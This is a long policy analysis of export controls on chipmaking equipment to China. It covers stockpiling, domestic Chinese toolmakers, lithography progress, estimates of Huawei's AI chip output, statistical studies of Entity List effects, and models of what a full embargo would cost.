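The committee predicts that China's production of advanced chips "would grind to a halt" without the five companies' equipment, but its data cannot establish that. The $38 billion figure combines new machines with parts and servicing, so it doesn't show how long existing fabs could run if only the new machines stopped coming.

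### Record imports and stockpiling

Chinese fabs bought so much partly because they expected to lose access. Washington has tightened its equipment rules repeatedly since 2022, and allied governments have usually announced theirs in advance. In March 2023 the Dutch government said it would restrict ASML's more advanced immersion machines, but ASML could keep delivering most of them until the end of that year.

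| Share of ASML's machines sold to China, by number | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Older DUV machines that print without water | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Once the better models were off limits, Chinese buyers turned to an older one, the NXT:1980i, and their orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. It can make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently and with lower yields. American rules barred its sale to advanced fabs but allowed sales to other Chinese buyers. China's equipment imports reached almost $26 billion in the first seven months of 2024, while American, Japanese and Dutch officials were discussing further limits, according to AJOT's *Chinese imports of chip gear hit record $26 billion this year*.

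In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (CSIS, November 2024), Gregory Allen interprets the surge as stockpiling. He cites the chief executives of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, who said in July 2024 that Chinese customers would soon buy less because they were still absorbing earlier purchases. Many of the machines counted as imports were probably still waiting to be installed and so were not yet making chips.

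The 2026 figures fit this explanation. China's imports of equipment for wafer fabs fell by 13% in the first four months of the year, while South Korea's rose by 38% and Taiwan's by 28% (SemiAnalysis, *ChipBook May '26 Edition*, 2026). Weak global demand was not the reason, because worldwide equipment sales in the third quarter were 45% higher than a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association. But fabs in China may also have bought less from abroad because they were switching to Chinese tools or because foreign toolmakers had long waiting lists, and the import figures don't separate these causes.

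The waiting lists also limit how much buyers could stockpile after new controls are announced. SemiAnalysis estimates that it takes 6 to 18 months from ordering a machine to making chips with it. A 150-day deadline like MATCH's would therefore be too short for many new orders, but fabs could still speed up deliveries of machines they had already ordered.

Direct imports from the United States understate how much China buys from American toolmakers. Those imports fell by more than a third in 2025, to about $2 billion, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Yet the three American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 fiscal years. They now build many machines in Singapore and Malaysia, which shipped $5.7 billion and $3.4 billion of equipment to China that year. CSIS attributes this shift partly to companies legally avoiding controls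 that applied only to exports from the United States.

Different analysts also count different goods. Silverado attributes 9% of China's 2025 equipment imports, about $4.6 billion, to the United States, which is more than twice Nikkei's figure. For 2024, Silverado's numbers imply total imports of about $49 billion, while TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) reports $47.1 billion. All these totals include machines for foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, which was upgrading its production in 2026 (*Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026)).

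### A ban on one buyer, a sale to another

Most chipmaking machines can make both old and new kinds of chip, so a toolmaker barred from supplying a listed fab could often legally sell the same model to an unlisted one.

Based on its accounts, Lam sold roughly $0.4 billion in 2023 and more than $3 billion in 2024 to Chinese companies that Washington had not yet restricted but would by February 2025. These estimates come from the difference between two shares of Lam's Chinese revenue. Companies already under restriction made up 29% of that revenue in 2023 and 7% in 2024. Including the companies restricted later, the shares were 39% and 59%.

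Some restricted and unrestricted buyers had the same owner. A Shenzhen city investment company owns Pengxinwei, a Huawei-linked fab that Washington put on the Entity List in December 2022. It also owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which Washington did not restrict until December 2024. For two years, an American supplier that needed a licence to sell to Pengxinwei could sell many of the same machines to its sister companies without one. CXMT also has a sister company in Beijing, which bought from all five toolmakers and which the committee does not class as restricted.

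The committee says only that Lam "may have" redirected its sales. A new fab buys most of its equipment in a short period, so SwaySure and Pengxinxu might have ordered heavily in 2024 even if Pengxinwei could have bought freely. The figures also don't show that any machine later moved from one fab to another. But the listings clearly came too late, because by December 2024 these companies had already bought billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Only five weeks before the listings, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) had described Huawei's network of fabs as a way around sanctions.

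### Chinese machines in Chinese fabs

Estimates of how much Chinese equipment the country's fabs use vary widely, mainly because some analysts measure spending and others count machines. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a Korean news report using data from a Chinese research firm, says Chinese suppliers received 23% of what fabs spent on new equipment in 2025 but accounted for 35% of installed machines. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives the same 35% figure.

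| Year | Chinese suppliers' share in China | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6% | Market share | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| 2023 | 14% | Market share | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| 2023 | 9.6% | Spending on equipment | CSIS |
| 2025 | 23% | Spending on new equipment | 이 |
| 2025 | 35% | Installed machines | 이; Wang |

The share of spending is lower than the share of machines because Chinese companies mostly make the cheaper ones. The 35% probably describes machines installed during 2025, although it has been taken to cover every machine in the fabs. For the share of all machines to rise to 35% from 25% the year before, the total number of machines would have had to grow by 40%, even if six in ten new ones were Chinese. If the figure covers only 2025 installations, well over 65% of the machines now running in China are likely to be foreign,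 and a ban on parts and servicing would affect most of the country's production lines.

Chinese suppliers do best in etching, cleaning and depositing thin films. AMEC, one of the largest, had more than 8,800 process chambers working on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). AMEC and Naura were among the world's ten largest chip equipment companies by revenue in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026). Chinese suppliers' share is much lower in inspection tools and close to zero in lithography.

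Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were telling chipmakers to show that at least half the equipment in any new capacity would be Chinese before they could get approval to build. The government has not published such a rule, and officials reportedly relax it for advanced lines, where Chinese tools are not ready. A Korean news story reposted on a defence forum, in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, instead describes the rule as one Chinese machine for every imported one. If the rule is real, foreign toolmakers will lose much of their Chinese business over time even without an embargo.

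The Chinese machines contain many foreign parts. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the committee, and European and Japanese suppliers can still supply many of the parts that American ones don't. Fabs are also finding their own ways to keep foreign machines running, such as taking consumable parts from one to repair another, an industry executive told Nikkei Asia.

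Manufacturers still do much of the servicing. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, and in 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own Chinese repair subsidiaries. BIS had approved none of the applications that the committee saw. The fabs could still get supplies from ASML, because most of its exports leave from the Netherlands and need no American licence.

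### Chinese lithography

A 2015 government roadmap set targets for a Chinese-made DUV immersion machine by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. The committee judged in October 2025 that China had not produced a commercially viable machine of either kind. By then, SMIC was testing a DUV prototype from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier.

China showed more signs of progress in 2026. In March, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's oldest lithography company, showed technology that it said was entirely its own (City News Service, *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026*, 2026). In July, ASML's shares fell on a report that a Chinese state-backed company was starting to mass-produce lithography machines, according to Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage*.

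Mass production of lithography machines would be a real advance, but how much it matters depends on what the machines can do. A scanner for advanced chips has to align dozens of layers to within a few nanometres, on thousands of wafers a day, for years. A company could build many machines that are good enough to make car chips but not AI processors. In April 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that ASML, Canon and Nikon were still the only companies able to make commercially viable lithography machines.

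China is further from making its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had used parts from older ASML machines to build a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to chips on the market. China should need less time because it knows the method works and has hired some former ASML engineers, but the optics and the light source still have to run reliably all day.

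### How many advanced chips China makes

SMIC publishes no figures for its advanced production lines. The House Select Committee says that SMIC's advanced capacity, and China's as a whole, grew only a little after Washington blacklisted the company in 2020 and added countrywide controls in 2022. Chinese companies held a low single-digit share of the world market for advanced processors. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei's partners have since planned large expansions at 7 and even 5 nanometres.

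Estimates of Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips in 2025 differ by a factor of four. American officials put it at no more than 200,000, while press reports put it at the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip at the time. Another analysis cited by the committee puts it at 800,000 because it assumes Huawei could draw on a stockpile obtained through a possible breach of the export rules. American companies were expected to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year, many of them two to four times as powerful as a 910C.

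Counts of Ascend chips can also include chips whose processor dies were made by TSMC, not SMIC. TSMC produced dies that ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips until it cut off the customer responsible in 2024. Huawei could have kept assembling chips from those dies in 2025, so some of that year's output may have relied on dies that got past the old controls.

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year before, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. A wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of this size, so a 40% yield gives about 32 good ones. Each 910C uses two dies, so making 250,000 a year would take about 16,000 wafers, or 1,300 a month, which is very little for a company of SMIC's size. If the yield figure is roughly right, memory supply and competition from Huawei's phones for the same production lines may have limited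 output as much as SMIC's machines did. TechInsights has since confirmed a better SMIC process, but its analysis of a finished chip can't show how many others failed.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is one of the tightest limits on China's production of advanced chips, and CXMT is the country's main hope of making enough of it. By late 2025 CXMT had reportedly given customers samples of HBM3, which SK Hynix had been mass-producing since 2022. Although CXMT had 10% of the world market for ordinary DRAM, in HBM it was about three years behind SK Hynix and had yet to show that it could produce in volume.

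The recent financial success of Chinese chipmakers is even less informative, because a worldwide memory shortage had raised prices sharply. CXMT's shares rose 466% on their first day of trading in 2026, and Semafor reports that Chinese chipmakers' profits rose 2,850% in the first half of the year. But SemiAnalysis found that in April the value of exports from the areas where CXMT has its fabs was 776% higher than a year before, while the volume grew far more slowly.

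### Did the controls cause the drive for self-sufficiency?

Critics of the controls say they pushed China into building its own equipment industry and cost American toolmakers sales. American Affairs (2026) argues that the controls forced the whole Chinese chip sector to advance "on a compressed timetable" and made domestic equipment Beijing's top industrial priority. Allen disagrees, arguing that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, that no change in American policy would now persuade it to stop, and that American toolmakers' Chinese revenue kept growing anyway.

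China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the ZTE ban of 2018, which supports Allen's account of where the policy came from. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and the 2015 roadmap set a target for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre production by 2020.

But Chinese fabs were not following the roadmap. In 2020 domestic toolmakers still had only 6% of their home market. That share more than doubled by 2023 and kept rising. The third round of the state's main chip investment fund, in 2024, raised about $48 billion, nearly as much as the first two rounds together. YMTC began removing American products in 2019, when no significant controls applied to it, because it feared they would come. Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese companies and officials more eager to replace foreign tools. The policy predates the controls,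 but they seem to have given fabs a much better reason to follow it.

Allen doubts that this eagerness produced faster progress. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the first controls, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that they were already spending about as much as they could use, while new rules deprived them of foreign parts and expertise. His other explanation is that fabs were stockpiling foreign machines and so had less need of Chinese ones. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, where much of the new effort may have gone. Growth was still strong in the first half of 2026, when sales rose by between 14% and 69% at most of eight leading Chinese toolmakers, according to 이.

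Allen also points out that China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without American controls to provoke it. Those industries show that selling freely to China doesn't prevent Chinese competition. They are weaker evidence about chipmaking equipment, which is far harder to copy. Washington tends to control the technologies that China finds hardest, so China would probably progress more slowly in controlled fields even if the controls didn't work.

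The three American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that controls had already cost them a great deal. But if Chinese fabs were buying early, as Allen himself argues, some of those sales would otherwise have come in later years, and the fall in imports in 2026 may partly be a result.

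He expects demand to move elsewhere when China can't buy, because someone still has to make the chips. Executives at ASML and KLA have told investors much the same. Record worldwide sales in 2026 are consistent with this view, but the AI boom would have filled toolmakers' order books anyway. A full embargo during a slump would hurt toolmakers much more.

A full embargo would also give Chinese fabs a stronger incentive to buy domestic equipment than the partial controls have. In 2025 they still spent about 77% of their equipment budgets on foreign machines. An embargo would open all of that demand to Chinese toolmakers, including demand from fabs that would much rather buy from Lam or ASML. The House Select Committee expects the opposite result, because fabs that can't get a complete set of machines would stop expanding, and Chinese toolmakers would lose the customers they learn from. The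 outcome depends mostly on lithography. Fabs will want Chinese equipment for the other steps if they can print wafers on the lithography machines they already own, but otherwise they will have little use for it.

These records don't show what China would have built without controls. In July 2019, Washington persuaded the Dutch government to block an EUV machine that SMIC had ordered. TSMC began selling chips made with such machines that year. With EUV, SMIC might have reached 5 nanometres years earlier, or it might have spent those years struggling to make the technology work, as larger companies have. Customs data omit machines that never arrived but include those that fabs bought early because they feared losing access. Without controls, China might well have imported less equipment in 2024 and still have made far more advanced chips.

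## What statistical studies of the controls have found

Economists have compared companies affected by US export controls with similar companies that were not. American suppliers lost market value, revenue and staff when the US restricted sales to their Chinese customers. Findings on Chinese innovation are mixed, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. Nearly all of these studies cover restrictions on named companies, which are much weaker than a full embargo.

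### Two ways to measure an effect

An event study measures how share prices respond to an announcement. Researchers estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market and subtract that from the actual movement. Suppose a supplier's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day Washington restricts exports to one of the supplier's customers, and the supplier's shares fall 1%, the "abnormal return" is −2.2%. It reflects what investors expect the control to cost the supplier, including the cost of any further controls they now fear.

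Difference-in-differences is better suited to slower changes, such as those in revenue or patents:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose companies on the Entity List averaged 100 patents a year before listing and 110 afterwards, while similar unlisted companies rose from 90 to 115. The effect of listing is (110 − 100) − (115 − 90) = −15. The listed companies filed more patents than before, but 15 fewer a year than if they had kept pace with the others.

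The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the export control. This is risky here because the US government doesn't choose its targets at random. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that productive and heavily subsidised companies were more likely to be put on the Entity List. Researchers therefore look for unlisted companies with a similar size, industry and history, and check that the two groups followed similar trends before the control. They can't match companies on anything missing from the data, such as secret military work.

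### American suppliers

The most detailed evidence on American losses comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) on US companies whose Chinese customers were added to the Entity List or two related BIS lists. Its event study covers 250 such cases between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. It measures the effects of listing individual buyers, not those of the countrywide chip rules of October 2022.

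The suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than expected in the 20 trading days after a listing, mostly in the first few days. Under a slightly different model, the fall had reached 2.7% by the second day, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.8%. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports a similar fall of 2.93% for American suppliers and a gain of 3.48% for Chinese suppliers. Investors apparently expected Chinese companies to pick up some of the lost business.

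Crosignani and colleagues estimate that suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or $130 billion in total. The total is less certain than the average percentage fall, because they appear to have calculated it by applying that percentage to the average supplier's market value. It would be too high if the largest companies lost a smaller percentage. The total also combines share-price reactions over more than a decade and does not measure lost sales.

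They compared the accounts of 126 affected suppliers with those of other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% relative to the comparison group, and the reported standard error implies a range of roughly 3 to 14%. Employment fell by 6.6%, with a range of about 1 to 12%. Operating profit also fell, though the evidence is weaker, and capital investment did not change significantly. These results are compatible with the growth in toolmakers' Chinese sales, because a company can grow more slowly than its peers.

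Banks also cut their term loans to affected suppliers by about 47%, judging by the paper's coefficients, while credit lines did not change significantly. Total committed credit fell by about 13%, though this result is only weakly significant. Banks charged higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods.

The suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. In the three years after a listing, their total number of customers fell by about 13%, with no significant increase in the United States, allied Asian countries or the European Union. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any list and took on fewer new Chinese customers. The paper's text gives the fall in new Chinese customers as 60 to 68%, but its coefficients imply about 40%. The data don't record how much each customer bought, but the fall in revenue suggests that larger orders from existing customers did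 not make up for the lost ones.

Suppliers in allied countries seem to have gained. Their revenue rose by about 14 to 17% relative to similar companies after Washington listed one of their Chinese customers. That is a lot to attribute to extra orders from one customer, so the estimate may include growth from other causes, and the authors call the evidence suggestive.

Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the Fed study, has argued that export controls hurt American companies' profitability. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* replies that what matters is their position relative to foreign competitors, and that effective controls must also block non-American suppliers. The allied companies' gains support that concern about foreign suppliers. But the Fed study covers controls that left many of those suppliers free to sell, so it can't show whether American companies would do better if their competitors had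 to stop selling too.

It is less clear whether the lost sales have hurt American innovation. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found no significant overall change in patenting by US companies in the same technical fields as listed Chinese companies. But patenting fell among the US companies that had previously worked with Chinese inventors.

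### Chinese companies

Studies of Chinese companies have reached different conclusions about whether the controls increase or reduce innovation. Cao and colleagues found that companies filed fewer patents after joining the Entity List. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found that companies filed more patents after an earlier US rule cut their imports. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in research spending. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied financial health instead and found that listed companies shrank dramatically.

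| Study | Companies and years | Main estimates | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Companies listed 2013–2019; patents from 2006 | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality | Fall in total patents is significant and similar in several models |
| Liu and colleagues | About 10,400 importers, 2000–2013 | R&D up 49.1%; patents up 41.3% | R&D rise not significant against closely matched importers |
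| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded companies, 2015–2022 | No significant change in R&D; assets down about 6% | Fall in assets not significant under a second method |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed companies, 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, jobs 33%, assets 36% | All three significant, but only for companies that kept reporting |

The two patent studies count different kinds of patents. Cao and colleagues include only invention patents and judge quality by how often later patents cite them. Liu and colleagues also include utility models, which cover smaller improvements and which China grants with less scrutiny. But they also found a rise in invention patents that China later granted, so weak applications can't explain the whole increase.

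The companies had also lost different things. The rule that Liu and colleagues studied took effect in 2007 and required licences to export certain civilian goods for military use in China. BIS had proposed controls on 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The researchers compared companies that had imported goods in the remaining 59 categories with companies that had imported only goods in the dropped ones. The affected companies lost access to goods, and many seem to have responded by doing more of their own research.

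A company on the Entity List may lose research partners as well as goods. In the World Bank study, the entire fall in patents came from companies that had previously worked with US inventors. Companies in the top tenth of their industry by patent stock were less affected. Losing an imported component may therefore encourage research, while losing the people a company learns from makes research harder. Neither study tests this explanation directly, and they cover different periods.

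Some of the large percentages describe small changes. Liu and colleagues report that patents related to the controlled goods rose by 361% among Chinese suppliers of those goods, an increase of about 0.07 patents per company per year. Among the importers, the chance of filing any patent in a given year rose by 2.8 percentage points.

Patents filed abroad are another imperfect measure. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that Chinese companies filed fewer of them after US restrictions because the American market had become less promising. Cao and colleagues measure quality using filings at the US, European and international patent offices, where citation records are better. Part of the fall in quality they found may therefore reflect lost sales prospects rather than worse research.

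A paper published in *Science* in September 2026 measures how much Chinese companies draw on published research. According to Huxiu's *被美国制裁后，中国企业开始疯狂读论文* (2026), the number of scientific papers cited in companies' patents rose by an average of 72.3% after the US put the companies on the Entity List. Reading more public research is a plausible way to adapt, since Washington can't stop them from doing it, but a company can cite more papers without getting closer to a working lithography machine.

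The disagreement about research spending comes partly from measuring it relative to company size. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised companies' research intensity by 16.58% in the following year. Research intensity is research spending divided by a measure of company size, often assets. Hayakawa and Yang point out that this ratio rises if a company shrinks while its research budget stays the same. However, they found a 6% fall in assets, which would raise the ratio by only about 6.4%. The rest of the disagreement may come from differences in the samples or in how each study accounts for Washington's choice of targets.

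Government support may have kept research budgets steady. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies to listed companies rose by about 23%, and that the increase was concentrated among those under a presumption of denial. Companies whose licences BIS reviewed case by case built up their inventories instead.

Estimates of how much companies shrank also differ widely. Hayakawa and Yang measured the first-year effect on publicly traded companies and counted every company in a listed group as affected. Albertson and colleagues included private companies and averaged the effect over five years. In their data, revenue was down 35% after one year and 82% after five, though the five-year figure covers only companies added to the list before 2020. Both studies may be roughly right about their own samples. The larger estimates deserve some caution because only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entities on the list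 had enough financial data to include.

Even these large losses did not significantly change the companies' solvency ratios, which measure their ability to meet their debts. But the study included only companies that reported for at least three years after their listing, so it would miss many that failed quickly.

The two studies reached opposite results on productivity. Hayakawa and Yang found that income per worker rose, while Albertson and colleagues found that sales fell faster than employment, which means revenue per worker fell. So it isn't clear whether listing makes the surviving companies more efficient.

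There is better evidence that listed companies change suppliers. In the New York Fed data, they formed about 50 to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than the comparison group did, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. This shows that they found replacements, but not that the replacements were as good.

### Why a full embargo could have different effects

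All these estimates depend on comparison with an unaffected group. A full embargo on chipmaking equipment would cut off every Chinese fab from its suppliers at once, leaving no unaffected Chinese fab for comparison.

Even for partial controls, the difference between two groups can overstate or understate China's loss. Suppose listing makes one company file 15 fewer patents a year, but some of its engineers move to an unlisted competitor, which files 10 more. The method gives −25, although China has lost only 5 patents. If the competitor instead files 10 fewer because it relied on the listed company's work, the method gives −5, although China has lost 25. Cao and colleagues found some harm of this second kind, since patenting also fell at unlisted Chinese companies in the same technical fields.

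A full embargo would also close many of the routes restricted companies still use to get what they need. Klement (2026), citing a European Commission study, reports in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* that US chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36% while other countries filled the gap. The 2007 rule reduced total supply more, but affected companies' imports of controlled goods from all countries still fell by only 55.4%. These companies' research therefore grew while they could still buy nearly half as much as before. A fab that couldn't get lithography machines, parts or repairs might have just as much reason to innovate but be far less able to.

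Subsidies would probably also help less under an embargo, because there would be fewer sellers and every chipmaker would need help at once. This suggests an embargo would do more immediate damage to Chinese production than the studies of listed companies imply. The studies are a much weaker guide to the longer term, because Chinese toolmakers would gain customers that now buy foreign machines.

American suppliers' direct losses would probably also be larger, since a countrywide ban would take away customers they can still serve. But the Fed estimates can't just be scaled up, because some suppliers have already dropped unlisted Chinese customers, and an embargo that also bound allies would stop foreign competitors from taking the orders. Economists have to use models to estimate the combined effect.

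## What models predict a full embargo would do

Researchers have modelled what American chipmakers would lose without Chinese customers, and how many AI chips China could make on its own. The cost models assume that a ban would cover every kind of chip, which no bill before Congress proposes, and that foreign competitors would be free to take the business. The forecasts of Chinese output differ less than their headlines do. Together, they imply that China's shortage of memory is currently worse than its shortage of lithography machines, so a ban on those machines might take a year or more to reduce its output of AI chips.

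### What American chipmakers would lose

In a 2020 study commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) modelled a complete ban on selling American chips to Chinese customers. BCG estimated that American chipmakers would lose 37% of their revenue and 18 percentage points of world market share within three to five years.

BCG's argument relies on a "virtuous cycle" in which worldwide sales pay for research, research produces better chips, and better chips bring in more sales. It argues that without China, companies would cut research, fall behind and lose customers in other countries too. This feedback seems to add a lot to the estimate. Chinese device makers bought only about 23% of the world's chips in 2018, so American firms would have to supply nearly four-fifths of that demand to lose 18 points of world market share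 in China alone.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, uses a simpler model with no feedback:

- China bought $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American firms supplied 50.7% of them. A full ban would therefore cost those firms about $77 billion a year.
- American chipmakers spend 17.7% of their revenue on research, so research would fall by nearly $14 billion.
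- Employment would fall in proportion to revenue, by more than 80,000 jobs.
- Each chip job supports 5.7 others in the US economy, so almost 500,000 more jobs would go.

| | BCG | ITIF |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | SIA | No sponsor named; most data from SIA |
| Lost revenue | 37% over three to five years | 24% in the first year |
| Lost research spending | $12 billion, or 30% | Nearly $14 billion, or 24% |
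| Lost chip industry jobs | 15,000–40,000, across a milder scenario and the full ban | More than 80,000 |
| Less research leads to fewer sales | Yes | No |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Semiconductors Fact Sheet* gives a third estimate, of $83 billion a year and 124,000 jobs. It cites the BCG study, so it is not an independent check.

BCG also modelled a milder scenario in which Washington kept its existing restrictions on named Chinese companies. In that scenario, BCG expected American firms to lose 8 points of market share and 16% of their revenue by 2025 at the latest. Washington instead tightened the restrictions considerably, but the downward spiral BCG predicted has not begun. American firms held 50.4% of the world market in 2024, according to ITIF, slightly above the 45 to 50% that BCG started from. Their research spending rose from about $40 billion, judging by BCG's percentages,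 to $56 billion. The AI boom explains much of this, and American firms might have grown even faster without the controls.

ITIF estimates that every $10 billion of lost sales cuts about $1.8 billion of research spending and 11,000 chip jobs. The jobs figure may be a little high, because Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers' employment fell somewhat less than their revenue under actual controls.

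A bigger problem is that the $77 billion covers memory, sensors and the cheap chips in cars and appliances as well as AI chips. None of the four rungs bans all of these. ITIF also leaves out chipmaking equipment, which rungs 3 and 4 do ban. If the chip industry's ratios applied to the three American toolmakers, losing their nearly $19 billion in annual revenue from China would cut research spending by roughly $3.4 billion and eliminate about 20,000 jobs.

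ITIF assumes that Washington does not use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, so foreign firms take all the lost sales. South Korean companies gain the most, $21 billion, and American firms' share of the world market falls to about 38%. If allied firms also had to leave China, and Chinese chipmakers sold no more than they do now, American firms would still lose $77 billion, but their competitors would shrink too, and the American share would be about 47%. Most of the predicted loss of leadership therefore comes from the assumption that allies would not join the ban.

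ITIF warns that Chinese firms would reinvest their extra revenue and catch up, but its model doesn't include this. The model divides the lost sales according to each country's current strength, which gives Chinese firms only $9 billion. After ten years, their world market share is 7.3%, about one percentage point higher than without a ban. These results give little support to the prediction that an embargo would create a powerful Chinese competitor.

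The usual reply to both studies is that other customers will buy what China can't. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) says Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) points out that Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips need much of the same memory and packaging capacity. When these are scarce, each H200 made for China leaves less for customers in the United States and allied countries.

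This reply is convincing for AI chips while the boom lasts. Nvidia has also already lost much of its Chinese business, and in May 2026 Jensen Huang said it had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to Forkast. The reply is much weaker for analog chips and sensors, which make up about $12 billion of ITIF's total, because AI data centre builders won't buy the chips that an embargo stops Chinese carmakers from buying.

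### How many AI chips China's scanners could print

AEI published enough of the inputs behind its forecast of millions of dies in 2026 for a rough calculation of how many AI chips that could mean:

AI chips a year = scanners × exposures per scanner ÷ exposures per wafer × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per AI chip

AEI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024. A scanner running every hour of the year could make 2.4 million whole-wafer exposures. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV must expose the dozen or so finest layers two to four times each, so 100 exposures per wafer is a reasonable round number. A wafer holds about 80 dies the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 910C, and each 910C contains two. AEI cites a yield as low as 20% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process.

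90 × 2,400,000 ÷ 100 × 80 × 0.20 ÷ 2 ≈ 17 million AI chips a year

That is more than ten times the 1.5 million Ascend chips that the research group Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026. Part of the difference arises because no scanner runs non-stop and many of the 90 went to fabs that make memory or ordinary chips. But even at half speed, the 90 scanners could print enough dies for 8.6 million chips. AEI mentions a Huawei target of 1.6 million dies for 2026, which eight or nine scanners could print at half speed with a 20% yield.

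Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, reach a similar conclusion by counting wafers. They estimate SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they call conservative. Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of those wafers.

Counted in dies, CFR's middle forecast for Huawei's 2026 output is higher than the 1.6 million in AEI's report. CFR, which uses its forecasts to argue that Huawei can't catch up, expects one million AI chips in its middle case and two million in its high case. At two dies per chip, the middle case needs two million dies. AEI's "millions" sounds far higher than CFR's forecasts mostly because the two think tanks measure different things. AEI counts dies, whereas CFR compares Huawei's total computing power with Nvidia's and finds that it comes to 4% or less in 2026.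 AEI itself puts China's current production at 1 to 2% of the capacity of the US-led industry.

Yield is a more serious source of disagreement. Morgan Stanley assumed a 30% yield for the Ascend 910B in 2025, rising to 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?*, TechInsights is more pessimistic about SMIC's newest process, N+3. It accepts that N+3 works for phone processors but expects yields to be too low for data-centre chips, which are much larger.

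Larger dies have lower yields because they are more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin a whole die. In an example from Epoch AI, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 12%, the 910C's dies of about 665 square millimetres would have a yield of 18%, and dies of 400 square millimetres would have a yield of 35%. The 400-square-millimetre dies also fit more closely on the wafer than the 910C's, so each wafer would produce about 50 good ones instead of 14.

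Huawei made this change with the Ascend 950, which entered mass production early in 2026. The chip uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, which SMIC makes on N+3, according to Epoch AI. It is slightly less powerful than the 910C on paper, but each wafer could produce more than three times as many chips. Its mass production suggests that TechInsights was too pessimistic about N+3. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) is more favourable to this approach. In its scenario, SMIC doubles its wafer capacity, and Huawei combines smaller dies with advanced packaging to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

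### Taking away scanners, then servicing

Rung 3 would not directly take away any of these scanners, because American companies don't make them. It could still delay a new production line by denying it American etching or inspection tools, which the calculation leaves out. Rung 4 would stop both the supply of new scanners and the servicing of old ones, and these two restrictions would have very different effects.

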